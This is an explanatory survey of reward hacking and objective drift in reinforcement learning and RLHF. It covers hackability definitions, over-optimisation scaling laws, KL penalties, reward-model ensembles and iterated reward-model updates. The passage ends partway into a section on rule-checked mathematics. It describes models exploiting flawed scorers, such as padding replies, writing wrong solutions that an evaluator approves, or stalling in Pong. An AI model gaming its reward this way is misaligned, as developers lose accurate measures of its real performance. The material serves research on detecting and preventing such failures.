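# Reward hacking and objective drift when the objective is learned or evolved with the agent

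## What it means to learn an objective, and how it can go wrong

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a system's score under its training objective rises while its performance on what its designers wanted falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites the well-known case of a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. That score came with the game and stayed fixed. Many current methods instead fit the scoring rule to data, revise it while the system trains, let the system compute it from its own answers, or search for it by a process like natural selection. Such a rule can be wrong from the start, as the boat game's score was, or it can become wrong during training. In the second case, called objective drift, the rule changes and its ranking of behaviours moves further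 from what the designers intended.

### The agent, its objective and the outside world

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game player or a language model, by trial and error. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are written θ. Each action earns a numerical reward, and training changes θ so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The total reward a policy earns on average is its return, J(π). For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the reply is the action, and the policy gives the probability of each reply (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

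Standard reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function as given. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates reward from fitness. The agent learns from reward during its lifetime, while an outer process uses fitness to judge whole lifetimes and select among reward functions. The two can differ. In one simulation, fitness counted only the time an agent spent without hunger, but the reward function that produced the highest fitness also punished thirst. Both may differ from the intended objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down.

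These methods have three parts in common. The first is an agent with parameters θ. The second is a learned objective with parameters φ, which scores each behaviour and is usually called a reward model if it is a network trained on human or machine judgements. The third is grounding, meaning information about the intended objective that comes from outside the training loop and that the agent cannot change, such as fresh human labels, real data or a program that checks proofs. Training pushes the agent toward a high score under φ, and only grounding ties φ to the intended objective.

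In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit φ once and hold it fixed. People compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns scores r such that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that maps any number to a probability. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons provide the reward model's grounding, and it receives no more once the fitting ends.

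Engineers can also update φ together with θ, either alternately or at the same time. This is called *co-training*, and each side learns from data that the other helped to produce. The reason for doing it is that the policy changes during training. According to *EvoRS* (2026), the reward system shapes each update of the policy, and the updated policy then produces a different range of answers for the reward system to score. The broader term is *co-evolution*. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a fairly strict test for it, which requires that at least two parts of the system change and that each put pressure on the other's further change, so exchanging messages is not enough.

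Some methods have no separate scorer and compute φ from the agent's own outputs. For example, the model may grade its own answer, or the answer it gives most often may count as correct. Any change to the model then also changes the grader. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) calls the resulting problem the "endogenous-loop failure mode" and points out that many of the mathematical guarantees that would be useful here assume tasks and evaluators that are fixed independently of the learner.

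Finally, an outer search can select φ. It trains agents under many reward functions and keeps the functions whose agents have the highest fitness, so the chosen reward is only as well grounded as the measure used to select it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts a reward as aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises the agent's fitness, and warns that agents which evolve together keep changing one another's fitness, so the search has no clear point at which it settles. Engineers now run a similar loop with language models that write the reward as code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how the model proposes a reward, a policy trains on it, and the policy's behaviour guides the revision.

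A small amount of grounding can be enough to prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that was trained on its own evaluations far past the point where its accuracy stopped improving. The reward kept climbing while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would approve. Supplying the evaluator with correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. This was one set-up, on reasoning problems with known answers, and the fraction needed could well be higher where correctness is harder to state. Grounding also doesn't have to involve human labour. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) observes that in formal mathematics a model may invent both the conjecture and the proof, and a proof checker can still reject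 a bad step, however confident the model is.

### When one score can rise while another falls

Suppose a language model can answer a question in three ways. A careful answer has a true value of 9, an ordinary answer 6, and a long, repetitive, padded answer 3. The numbers are arbitrary, but the padding is realistic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that human raters tend to favour longer replies, that reward models learn this preference, and that policies then fill their text with repetition and formatting.

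Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of the danger. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so two rewards can be unhackable even if one gives equal returns to policies that the other ranks differently.

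Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it omits the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A score that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). Small changes in the true values can matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a score that counts all rooms equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same score is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

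Such safe cases almost never occur once a policy can choose among actions at random, as language models do when they sample replies. For example, a learned score of 9 for the careful answer, 5 for the ordinary one and 4 for the padded one ranks all three correctly. But a model that gives the careful answer 45% of the time and the padded one 55% has a higher average score than a model that always gives the ordinary answer (6.25 against 5) and a lower average true value (5.7 against 6). To rule out every such reversal, the gaps between the scores would have to be exactly proportional to the gaps between the true values.

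The general reason is that a return adds up the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Two rewards are therefore like two tilted planes over the same ground. Unless they tilt in exactly the same direction, some step goes up on one and down on the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies allows small changes to the action probabilities in every direction, the only unhackable pairs are those that order all its policies identically and those in which one reward is constant. Considering only policies that already score nearly as well as possible does not help, since that set allows the same small changes. For any reward on a finite set of policies, however, there is always a second reward that is not constant, orders the policies differently, and forms an unhackable pair with the first.

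This is less worrying than the theorem might suggest, because the definition requires only that a bad step exist, and training may never take it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not specify how well or badly the resulting policy performs.

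*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that requiring unhackability is too restrictive and instead sets a threshold on the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the definition requires the score to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, so that the score is reasonable to optimise. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the score then earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a definition that is more convenient for following a training run, in which an update induces reward hacking if the return under the training reward rises and the return under the intended reward falls.

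### Exploitation, drift and decay

Poor work can score highly in three ways, each needing a different repair. The agent may exploit a flaw in a fixed φ, φ may move toward what the agent already does, or φ may decay because nothing tests it any longer. The last two are objective drift in the broad sense. For each failure, the table gives figures for the careful, ordinary and padded answers, in that order.

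| Failure | Stage | Learned scores | Share of answers (%) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Start | 8 / 5 / 10 | 25 / 70 / 5 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| | Midway | 8 / 5 / 10 | 70 / 15 / 15 | 7.85 | 7.65 |
| | End | 8 / 5 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 90 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Drift toward the agent | Start | 9 / 6 / 3 | 25 / 70 / 5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| | φ refitted | 6 / 9 / 3 | 25 / 70 / 5 | 7.95 | 6.6 |
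| | Agent retrained | 6 / 9 / 3 | 5 / 95 / 0 | 8.85 | 6.15 |
| Decay | Start | 9 / 6 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| | φ changes untested | 9 / 4 / 10 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| | Padding returns | 9 / 4 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 90 | 9.9 | 3.6 |

Under exploitation, the flaw is present from the start because φ gives padded answers a score of 10. It does little harm at first because the model seldom pads, and score and true value correlate at about 0.37 over its starting answers. Early training moves the model from ordinary to careful answers, which raises both average score and average true value. With further training, padded answers come to dominate. This is a small example of over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a better score still means better work.

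The usual safeguard is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example, the midway policy is 0.65 nats from the start and the final one about 2.5. RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, as Liu and colleagues describe. With a multiple of 2, the midway policy scores about 6.5 and the final one 4.8, so the midway policy, which is the better of the two, has the higher penalised reward.

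In drift toward the agent, φ starts out entirely right. Suppose the engineers then refit it on data that treat the model's most common answer as correct. The ordinary answer's score rises to 9 and the careful answer's falls to 6. The average score jumps from 6.6 to 7.95 before the model's replies change at all, and the KL divergence is still zero because it measures only changes in the policy. Further training then nearly eliminates the careful answers. True value falls only modestly here, from 6.6 to 6.15, but training no longer rewards improvement, and another refit of the same kind would confirm the mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots.

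φ can decay after training has succeeded. Once the model gives only careful answers, φ no longer receives ordinary or padded ones, so errors in how it would score them have no effect. If φ keeps changing through further refits or random mutation, its score for padding can drift from 3 to 10 unnoticed, because every measurement on the model's current answers still looks perfect. The damage appears when padded answers return, for instance when a new model is trained from scratch on the same φ. Occasionally testing φ on stored examples of bad answers would have caught the drift.

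There is less direct evidence for decay than for exploitation. The nearest case is in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), which describes a judge model that had to infer its own grading criteria and was trained each round on its own previous verdicts. Although the answers stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. No agent was pushing it in that direction, so a scorer can drift by itself when nothing outside corrects it. But the judge was trained on its own verdicts, which is a stronger influence than disuse, so this case doesn't show whether disuse alone would have the same effect.

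Goal misgeneralisation differs from all three because the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal from it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin that was always at the end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when all the feedback in training is correct, so there is no fault in φ to repair. More varied training situations can still help.

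## Training against a reward model that is held fixed

In standard RLHF the reward model φ stays fixed while the policy trains, so it can't drift, but the policy can still exploit its errors. Researchers have measured this and used the results to write formulas for how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before true quality falls.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The engineers start with a model that has already learned to imitate good human-written answers. For each prompt x it writes two replies, and an annotator picks the better one. The rule already described, which applies σ to the difference between the replies' scores, is called the Bradley–Terry model. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Writing r(x, y) for the score of reply y, and given M comparisons, each with a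 winner w and a loser l, the engineers choose the φ that maximises the log-likelihood

L(φ) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ)).

The scorer is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number. Liu and colleagues show that if this number is a weighted sum of the model's internal features, fitting the weights is logistic regression on the feature differences between the two replies in each pair. The likelihood has terms only for the pairs that annotators judged.

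There are two common ways to use the finished score. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n replies and the engineers keep the one with the highest score. The model's weights stay as they were, but the replies that users receive follow a new distribution, at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the old one. That is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In reinforcement learning the weights do change, so as to maximise

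E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and τ the weight of the KL penalty. The exact solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/τ) and then rescales. With τ = 1, a reply that scores 3 points more than another becomes about 20 times likelier relative to it than before. In practice engineers approach this solution with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps.

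### Why a score that fits its data fails on the outputs that training seeks out

Suppose one reply in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model give it the highest possible score. About 0.2% of the training comparisons will include such a reply, so the reward model can get all of these comparisons wrong with almost no loss of measured accuracy. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 will draw at least one such reply 63% of the time, and will then return one. Reinforcement learning is worse because it can train the policy to produce the flaw often.

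In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a reward model's behaviour its training comparisons do not determine. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons. At the largest size they trained this way, accuracy on a task of summarising online posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 replies more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the reward models lowered agreement between them further, especially under a weak KL penalty.

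So the human comparisons determine the reward model's scores for ordinary replies, but many of its scores for other replies depend on accidents of pretraining. Wang and colleagues describe optimisation as pushing towards those other replies, where training data were sparse and surface features dominate the score.

### How true quality rises and then falls

The founding experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score, measured in standard deviations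 with the starting policy's average set to zero.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at the start and β how strongly over-optimisation bends the curve down. Both depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-n, the derivative α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the curve peaks at a height of α²/(4β). One of the paper's captions gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the derivative α − β log d − β is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the height of the peak is β times that distance.

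With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The average gold score is then 1.25 standard deviations above the start. The whole gain would be gone at d = 5, but that would take around 200 billion samples per prompt, too many to draw in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a long run can lose its whole gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 standard deviations when d ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats, and is back at zero by about 148 nats.

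Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict the curve up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula also describes methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fit GPT-4-judged win rates as a function of d with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

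True quality falls as the proxy score rises only if the proxy's errors depend on the kind of reply. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They attribute most of β to errors of this sort. Noise alone would reduce the gain in quality but not reverse it. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score brings on average Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality, which is half a point when the variances are equal.

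The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can be much less regular. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies, as ranked by the proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a strange sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than "A sponge". The gold score also has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, more broadly, labels may differ from what people actually want, and that their experiment leaves out this second source of over-optimisation.

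Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Since they tested only two sizes, with models from 2022, I would not assume this reassuring result holds for current systems. They also warn that the curves may not hold for a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

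### When a KL penalty fails to protect true value

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the replies on which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely at this if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows.

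The proof moves a small amount of the original policy's probability, such as 10/t, onto replies that score above a high threshold t. The table shows the results for a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it is e^(−t). The last column uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, another measure of the distance between distributions.

| Tail of the reward | Threshold t | Share of replies moved | Rise in average reward | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
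|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (1/t³) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| Heavy (1/t³) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |
| Light (e^(−t)) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 991 |
| Light (e^(−t)) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 | about 1,000,000 |

Raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain in reward almost to zero with the heavy tail, but leaves it near 10 nats with the light tail. Kwa and colleagues show that under a heavy tail, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. If true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the original can have hardly any more true value, so almost all the extra reward is error.

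The theorem assumes that the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, and it shows only that such policies exist, so training may well find other policies. Bounding the reward rules the problem out, but clipping the reward to bound it can misstate the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent would then ignore huge gains or losses. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit.

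Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case on random text. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the original by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for that much divergence. So heavy tails probably don't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and true value are dependent, so that the replies with the largest errors also tend to be bad. This can cause problems even when the tails are light. In one of their counterexamples, the errors average zero at every level of true value but occur only among middling replies, so strong selection returns middling replies.

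Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy more for making a very rare reply much more common. This could work because the penalty now rises with the threshold, as the last column of the table shows. They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain, and in their experiments it kept proxy and gold scores closer together than KL did. Those experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward, so they don't show how often ordinary training needs this change.

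### Stopping early and penalising distance

The simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. Under the best-of-n formula, overshooting the peak value of d by 40% loses only 16% of the peak gain, but doubling it loses all of the gain. The peak is hard to locate because engineers working with human labels have no gold curve to watch. They have to pay for fresh judgements or score the replies with a model that was not used in training.

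A KL penalty is the usual substitute, but Gao and colleagues found that it did little more than stop the run early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. They caution that this could depend on the training settings. The penalty can also lower the final gold score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and this reduced the score noticeably. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that real systems estimate the divergence from samples and clip the estimate, which adds an error that the textbook objective omits.

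More recent work suggests that the path training takes matters, as well as how far the policy moves from the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines resets, in which engineers periodically make the current policy the new reference. In theory, k stages with penalty weight τ should produce the same policy as one stage with weight τ/k, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/τ) again. The reward model's scores were roughly the same, but true reward was significantly higher with resets. Since the end points should be identical, the paper explains the difference by how the policy changes during training. This result goes against the simple view that a penalty only determines when training stops.

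### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust any reply on which they disagree. Suppose five of them give a padded answer 10, 9, 10, 3 and 9, and all give a careful answer 8. The padded answer has the higher mean, 8.2 to 8, but it loses if the engineers instead use the lowest score (3) or the mean minus half the variance (4.7).

Coste and colleagues tested both rules, using five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Each had 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation, even at 12,500 samples. Under PPO, the rules only reduced over-optimisation,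 but adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model needed, prevented it without a notable loss in performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion with human preference data. Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared certain errors. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured quality, and assistants overused stock answer formats. An ensemble detects errors through disagreement among its members, so it misses a mistake they all learned from the same data. In the example above, changing the dissenting 3 to a 10 makes the padded answer win under every rule.

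The comparisons determine only the differences between scores within a prompt, so each reward model can add a different constant to all its scores for that prompt. Taking the lowest of five scores is then meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Running five large reward models is costly, which led *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) to look for an uncertainty estimate that works with a single trained one. However engineers obtain the uncertainty, they need a rule for turning it into a penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one by imagining an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of a reply's reward with a worse one but pays for the change in KL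 divergence. The resulting score is

r̃ = −κ log E[exp(−r/κ)],

where a smaller κ makes the score more pessimistic. If the uncertainty is normal with mean μ and variance s², this comes to μ − s²/(2κ), so the familiar subtraction of variance is a special case.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic. PPO on the ordinary reward model did much worse without a KL penalty than with one, while on the pessimistic model the penalty was unnecessary. Removing the penalty would be an improvement, since it holds back good changes along with bad ones. But pessimism has the same limitation as an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that worst-case methods of this type account for having too few comparisons, but not for what pretraining left out of the model's representations.

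### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model raised the peak, with β falling smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement, but four times as much new data did. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the reward model was nearly as large as the policy.

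Newer reward models still need to be used with care. *APLOT* (2025) trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on 40,000 comparisons and used a 27-billion-parameter model to provide the gold score. Its method adds an adaptive margin to reward model training. With this method, unlike the alternatives, the gold score kept rising across the whole range of KL divergence tested. That is encouraging for best-of-n, though the score may fall beyond that range.

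Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the most thorough re-test, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, and selected from up to 8,192 replies per prompt. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M fitted that proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the finding that growth is very slow.

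Their theory explains why returns diminish so quickly. M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies, and the policy can only profit from replies it has information about. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of N draws lies about s√(2 log N) above the mean. Together with a similar limit from the KL budget K, this gives

gain ≤ s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. On the fitted curve, matching the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion. That is a long extrapolation, but it makes the point that more labels of the same kind will not buy much additional optimisation.

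The formula also gives a rule for the budget, which should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons, the rule gives a budget of about 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 5.7 if p is 0.001, but nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. Aouad and colleagues confirmed the dependence on M for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled replies. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work, so the rule is untested in the setting where engineers would most want to use it.

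## Updating the reward model while the agent trains

A fixed reward model fails on replies that its training comparisons never covered. The natural remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes and to refit the score to them. Round k of this loop has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two replies to each of a set of prompts.
2. A labeller picks the better reply in each pair, which gives a new dataset Dₖ.
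3. Engineers fit the reward model φₖ to Dₖ, often together with the datasets from earlier rounds.
4. They train the policy against φₖ and start the next round.

The loop can repair exploitation because a policy that exploits a flaw also produces examples of it. Take the reward model that gives padded answers 10 points and careful ones 8. When 5% of the policy's answers are padded, 9.5% of pairs contain exactly one padded answer. When 15% are padded, 25.5% do, so the labeller has more chances to mark padding as worse, and refitting the reward model on those labels lowers the score for padding. But at 99.9% padding, only 0.2% of pairs are mixed, and comparing two padded answers can't show that a careful one would have been better. New labels are therefore most useful before the policy exploits the flaw in nearly every answer.

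### Early and continuing labels in games and robotics

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) updated the reward model continuously instead of in rounds. While the agent played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot, the system cut its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and showed pairs of clips to a person, who marked the better one. A neural network trained on all the comparisons so far predicted the reward, and the agent trained on those predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. On eight robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward.

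A reward that keeps changing causes its own difficulties, so Christiano and colleagues chose training algorithms that cope well with one. On the Atari games, they also trained the reward predictor on some comparisons before the agent began to learn. Otherwise the agent might have learned something bad from an untrained predictor and never recovered. They requested labels less often as training went on, roughly halving the rate each time the training time doubled. This gave the predictor a good start and left some labels for situations the agent reached only later.

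To test whether the later labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with the same number of comparisons, all gathered at the beginning. A program labeled the comparisons using the true reward, so human error played no part. These agents did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent visits different situations as it improves, so a predictor trained on early play captures only part of the true reward.

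This is good evidence that timing matters, because success was measured by the game's own score, which the agent never received. The evidence is limited to fairly simple tasks, with three runs per game and five per robot task. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. Its method beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games, but it too had some reward hacking problems.

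### What carries over between rounds of RLHF

Language models are expensive to train, so engineers usually update the reward model in separate rounds and have to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the options over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million. As in the experiments on fixed reward models, a larger gold model replaced human labellers. It had 7 billion parameters and labelled replies to 1,000 prompts in each round.

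The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every option.

Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage came from having more data, since this reward model had four times as much by the fourth round. But Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on the latest comparisons alone and on an equal-sized sample from all rounds. Both models did much better than the first-round model with the same amount of data, so comparisons of newer replies helped in themselves. Old comparisons may also help because they contain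 bad replies that the updated policy no longer produces.

Combining old reward models was less effective than keeping all the data. Averaging the scores of the models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using only the latest one, and neither did averaging their weights. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging scores worked considerably better and came close to the results from keeping all the data.

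The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Resetting the policy to its original state each round was the most reliable option, although it discarded what the policy had learned. When each round continued from the previous policy, over-optimisation in the second round did lasting damage that better reward models did not undo by themselves, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. The policy's replies had become less varied, which left further training with few different replies to learn from. Starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights produced steady improvement, but could not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

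Average scores also overstated the agreement between the learned and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round.

These results probably show the loop at its best, because the same gold model supplied the training labels and the final measurement, so the labels had no errors by that standard. If the policy had learned to exploit the gold model, neither the labels nor the final measurement would have shown it. With people as labellers, the same loop could make the reward model match the labels more closely while the labels moved away from what people want.

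There is also no general proof that the rounds settle down. Wolf and colleagues relate the loop to the theory of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that change the data they predict. Write D(φ) for the replies of a policy trained against φ, and ℓ for the error in predicting the labels. A reward model φ* is *performatively stable* if

φ* = argmin over φ of E[ℓ(φ)], with the average taken over replies from D(φ*).

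A reward model is stable if refitting it on the replies that it brought about leaves it unchanged. Repeated refitting converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes in the model's parameters φ cause only small changes in D(φ), the resulting distribution of replies. PPO generally breaks the last condition, since a slight change in reward can lead to a very different policy.

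Even a stable reward model can be wrong about replies that the policy never writes. If φ gives careful answers 2 points when they deserve 9, the policy stops writing them, so they no longer appear in new comparisons that could raise their score. The loop therefore corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates, unless the policy keeps some variety or the labeller also sees replies from other sources.

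### Rule-checked solutions in mathematics

Refitting a reward model with new human labels takes time. In mathematics, a program can check many answers instead, so the reward model can be updated at every training step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this while training a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem, 16 in *Cooper*, and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's mean. A reward model of the same size scored each solution, given the problem and a reference answer.

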